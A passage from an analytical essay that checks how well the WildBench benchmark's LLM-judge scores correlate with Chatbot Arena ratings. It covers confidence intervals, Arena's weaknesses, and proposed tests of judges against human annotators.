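| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 8 |

WB-Reward does best in every column. The paper's abstract gives its 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena as a result for "top-ranking models", but a bullet point on the conference poster by Lin and colleagues leaves out that qualification. Over all 14 models, the benchmarks' results are closer together, and AlpacaEval overtakes WB-Score. WB-Reward reverses the order of only one fewer pair of models than Arena-Hard does.

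This comparison seems to be a fairly easy test, since even AlpacaEval, whose tasks are short and simple, reaches a correlation of 0.952 over all 14 models. The models' Arena ratings run from 980 to 1251, so voters should prefer the best model to the worst about 83 percent of the time. Most reasonable benchmarks can rank models spread that widely in roughly the right order.

### How much six models can show

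Anyone can check the 0.984 correlation from the paper's main results. The six models have an average WB-Reward of 9.6 and an average Arena rating of 1197.5. The table shows each model's difference from each average and the product of the two differences.

| Model | WB-Reward | Arena rating | Reward minus average | Rating minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 34.6 | 1251 | 25.0 | 53.5 | 1,336 |
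| Claude 3 Opus | 20.1 | 1232 | 10.5 | 34.5 | 361 |
| Llama-3-70B | 21.0 | 1213 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 176 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7.2 | 1187 | −2.4 | −10.5 | 26 |
| Mistral Large | −10.5 | 1158 | −20.1 | −39.5 | 795 |
| Llama-3-8B | −14.6 | 1144 | −24.2 | −53.5 | 1,296 |

The products add up to 3,990. The squared distances add up to 1,861 for the rewards and 8,826 for the ratings, so

r = 3,990 / √(1,861 × 8,826) ≈ 0.985.

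This matches the published figure apart from rounding.

Lin and colleagues give no margin of error for the correlation, but it can be estimated with Fisher's method, a standard approximation. The method converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 0.58 for the six models here. For WB-Reward, z is 2.41, with a 95 percent interval from 1.28 to 3.54. Converting back gives correlations from 0.86 to 1.00. The same calculation for Arena-Hard gives 0.37 to 0.99.

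I calculated these intervals myself, assuming that the six models are independent random draws from a larger population and that scores and ratings together follow a bell-shaped distribution. The models aren't random draws, because Lin and colleagues picked the top of the list, and they aren't independent, because two are Claude 3 models and two are Llama 3 models. The real uncertainty is probably larger.

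Overlapping intervals don't prove that two benchmarks are equally good, especially when both are compared with the same ratings of the same models. Williams's test is designed for that situation. Applied to the paper's figures, it gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if WB-Reward and Arena-Hard tracked Arena equally well: about 18 percent with these six models and about 10 percent with all 14. WB-Reward may well be the better predictor, but the data are too limited to establish it.

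Llama-3-70B accounts for most of the gap in the top six. Arena-Hard ranks it below Claude 3 Sonnet, while voters rank it above. Without Llama-3-70B, Arena-Hard's correlation rises to 0.967 and WB-Reward's to 0.990.

The cutoff at six models also matters, and the paper doesn't explain it. The seventh model, Qwen1.5-72B, has an Arena rating of 1143, one point below Llama-3-8B. Adding it lowers WB-Reward's correlation from 0.984 to 0.915, Arena-Hard's from 0.909 to 0.888, and WB-Score's from 0.955 to 0.862. WB-Reward still has the highest correlation, but WB-Score falls below Arena-Hard.

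The top six also leave out GPT-4o, which had the highest Arena rating but no Arena-Hard score, and the January version of GPT-4-Turbo, which had no AlpacaEval score. For the six highest-rated models in the paper's main results, whether or not they had other scores, WB-Reward's correlation is 0.90.

WB-Reward holds up better on a larger group of models. Across all 23 models in the main results that have an Arena rating, its correlation with that rating is 0.96, with an interval from about 0.91 to 0.98. I would quote 0.96 instead of the 0.98 correlation, since it uses all the available models and doesn't depend on a cutoff.

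### Two different groups of users

WildBench's tasks come from WildChat users, while the Arena ratings come from people who visited a different website with different requests. In their discussion, Lin and colleagues respond that both sets of requests come from real users on the web, and that the Arena ratings they chose cover hard English requests, as WildBench does. They say an exact match of users and tasks is practically impossible because WildChat's users are anonymous and Arena doesn't publish its data. They conclude that this is the best possible way to compare their scores with human ratings.

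The first part of this defense is reasonable. If a ranking based on one group's requests predicts another group's votes, it probably isn't specific to either group. Arena-Hard takes its tasks from Arena itself, which should have given it an advantage in this comparison, but WB-Reward did at least as well.

But a better comparison was possible. The researchers could have shown people pairs of answers to WildBench's own tasks and asked which was better, which would have avoided the need to match two populations. They could also have run their judge on real Arena votes, some of which the site has released. Xu and colleagues used a public set of 55,000 votes, which they date to June 2023.

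### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

A correlation with Arena is only as informative as Arena's ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which WildBench's second author, Yuntian Deng, co-wrote, argues that some companies could influence their own ratings. A few providers tested several private versions of a model on the site and could withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

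Publishing only the best score from many versions of a model inflates its rating, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a typical error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B in the WildBench study is 19 points.

The same paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In its experiments, access to such data produced relative gains of up to 112 percent on Arena-Hard. A company that trains on Arena requests may therefore improve its Arena rating more than its model's general quality. If so, a benchmark with tasks from elsewhere, such as WildBench, would agree less with Arena because that training didn't affect its scores.

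In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, disputes some of the facts, including the claim that open-source models make up only 8.8 percent of the leaderboard. LMArena puts the share at 40.9 percent and says the lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download. That correction concerns which models appear on the site and doesn't change the effect of publishing the best of 27 scores.

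It is hard to say how much any of this affected the ratings in the WildBench study, which date from May 2024, almost a year before Llama 4.

Poor votes can also make rankings unreliable. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) found that this can happen when only 10 percent of votes are poor, for example because visitors have no particular reason to answer carefully. Careless votes should distort rankings most where two models are already close.

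Voters may also share the judge's taste for a certain style, in which case the two would agree for the wrong reason. Length is the easiest part of style to check. Over the 14 models, average answer length has a correlation of 0.554 with the Arena ratings. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line relationship with length accounts for 31 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 95 percent for WB-Reward. A shared liking for long answers therefore can't explain most of the match, and some of the 31 percent may arise because better models have more to write.

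Formatting, confidence and a friendly tone are harder to rule out, because the study doesn't measure them. In the Python task from earlier, a voter who doesn't run the scripts might prefer the well-explained one with the bug, and so might the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of LLM judges, separates the assumption that they can stand in for human judgment from the assumption that they are capable evaluators. A correlation with Arena is evidence for the first assumption, but much weaker evidence for the second on tasks where people can't easily see which answer is right.

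### Later models and close ones

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 models, including several that the original study lacked, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their published scores give a Pearson correlation of about 0.97 between WB-Reward and Arena. They date the Arena ratings to May 15, 2024, which must be a mistake, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out that June. The work appeared in November 2025 but includes only models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show whether WildBench still agrees with voters about the models of 2025 and 2026. WildBench's judge and all three of its baselines are much weaker than the best of those newer models.

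The high correlation also depends on including models of very different ability. When Xu and colleagues considered only pairs of models less than two points apart, WB-Reward's τ fell from 0.900 to 0.455. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's fell further, from 0.869 to 0.196. They estimate that recent research papers report improvements of about two points on WildBench. A researcher who cites the 0.98 correlation to support a gain of that size is relying on a test that mostly compared models much further apart.

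Human votes don't always reproduce Arena's ranking either. Xu and colleagues took the 55,000 public votes and ranked models only by how they did against one fixed opponent, much as AlpacaEval does with its baseline. Across ten choices of opponent, the τ with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, and it was lowest with AlpacaEval's own baseline, a version of GPT-4. Part of a disagreement with Arena can therefore come from the choice of opponents, even when every verdict is human. The result doesn't show that LLM judges are better than people, because these rankings use few votes for each pair of models and cover a different set of models.

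### Agreeing about models and agreeing about answers

A judge can rank models almost exactly as people do and still be wrong about a large share of individual answers. Suppose five models each answer 1,000 tasks, and people compare each answer with one from a baseline model. Suppose also that the judge agrees with people on 70 percent of the tasks, and that its mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer.

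| Model | People prefer it to the baseline | The judge prefers it to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% |
| B | 60% | 54% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 46% |
| E | 30% | 42% |

For model A, people prefer 700 of the answers. The judge picks 490 of these and 90 of the 300 that people rejected, so it picks 580 in total. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 40 points to 16, but the models stay in the same order, and the judge's totals plotted against people's lie on a straight line. With random variation added, the correlation would typically still be about 0.97, even though the judge is wrong on three tasks out of ten, compared with five for guessing.

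A judge can also agree with people on most tasks and still get the overall result wrong. Suppose people split evenly between two models on 1,000 tasks, and the judge agrees with them on 950. If all 50 mistakes favor the same model, that model wins 550 to 450.

The Arena study compares only averages, so it doesn't show whether the judge is right about single answers. A developer choosing between models mainly needs the ranking to be right, but people who read individual verdicts to find a model's weaknesses, or use them as training data, need each verdict to be right.

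People reviewed WildBench's tasks and checklists, but Lin and colleagues report no study in which people compared or graded the models' answers. On Hugging Face, they describe the leaderboard as a place for "collecting human feedback" as well as showing results, but the paper includes no feedback collected there.

The closest evidence is the earlier test of WildBench's pairwise prompt, in which GPT-4o agreed with people on 74 to 96 percent of pairs from four other datasets. Those tasks had no checklists, and WildBench uses a different judge model, so agreement on WildBench itself could be higher or lower.

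The fifth premise, that the averages agree with people, is therefore well supported for 2024 models that differ clearly in ability, but has little support for models whose scores are a few points apart.

### Testing the judge against people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human judges. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. The idea is to ask whether the model agrees with the group as well as one of its own members does. For WildBench, three people and the judge would each give a verdict on the same pairs of answers, and the test would go as follows:

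1. Leave one person out. For each task, measure how well the judge's verdict matches those of the two remaining people, and how well the absent person's verdict matches them.
2. Calculate the share of tasks on which the judge matches them at least as well as the absent person does (call it J), and the share on which the absent person matches them at least as well as the judge does (P). Ties count toward both.
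3. Use a t-test to check whether J is greater than P − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that the judge is much cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this with each of the other people left out, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which means two out of three.

Suppose that on 100 tasks the judge does better than the absent person on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then J is 0.80 and P is 0.85. With an allowance ε of 0.2, the t-test gives a p-value below 0.01, so the judge wins this round even though the person did slightly better. The judge would lose with no allowance, so the researchers have to choose ε before they see the results.

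The test compares the judge with a person on the same tasks, so it accounts for how often people agree with each other. A 70 percent rate of agreement with the majority may be poor on a task where people nearly always agree, but as good as anyone can do on a matter of taste such as the G20 essay.

The original test is hard to apply to WildBench because it requires the same people to judge every task, and few people could competently judge Python scripts, poetic essays and spreadsheet formulas. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of tasks with three human verdicts for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's. It measures agreement within the group before and after the swap, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most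 10 percent. If agreement among people is 0.40, disagreement may rise from 0.60 to 0.66, so agreement with the model included may fall to 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on summaries might still fail on WildBench's coding problems. The test is meaningful only if people agree with each other to some extent, and Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum agreement of 0.2. Some of WildBench's creative tasks might not reach that.

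About 100 tasks were often enough, so a first test of WildBench would take around 300 human verdicts. These would cost $90 at the rate AlpacaEval's developers quoted, $300 for a thousand comparisons. The real cost would be several times higher because WildBench's tasks are much longer and checking code requires a programmer. It would still be small compared with the cost of building the benchmark, and the model answers are already public.

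Whoever runs such a test should also record who judged what. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that studies of long generated texts often fail to report who gave the judgments and how to interpret them. The verdict of someone who ran both image-deleting scripts on Windows is worth more than that of someone who only read the explanations. Because GPT-4-Turbo is being withdrawn, the test should now be run on whichever model replaces it.
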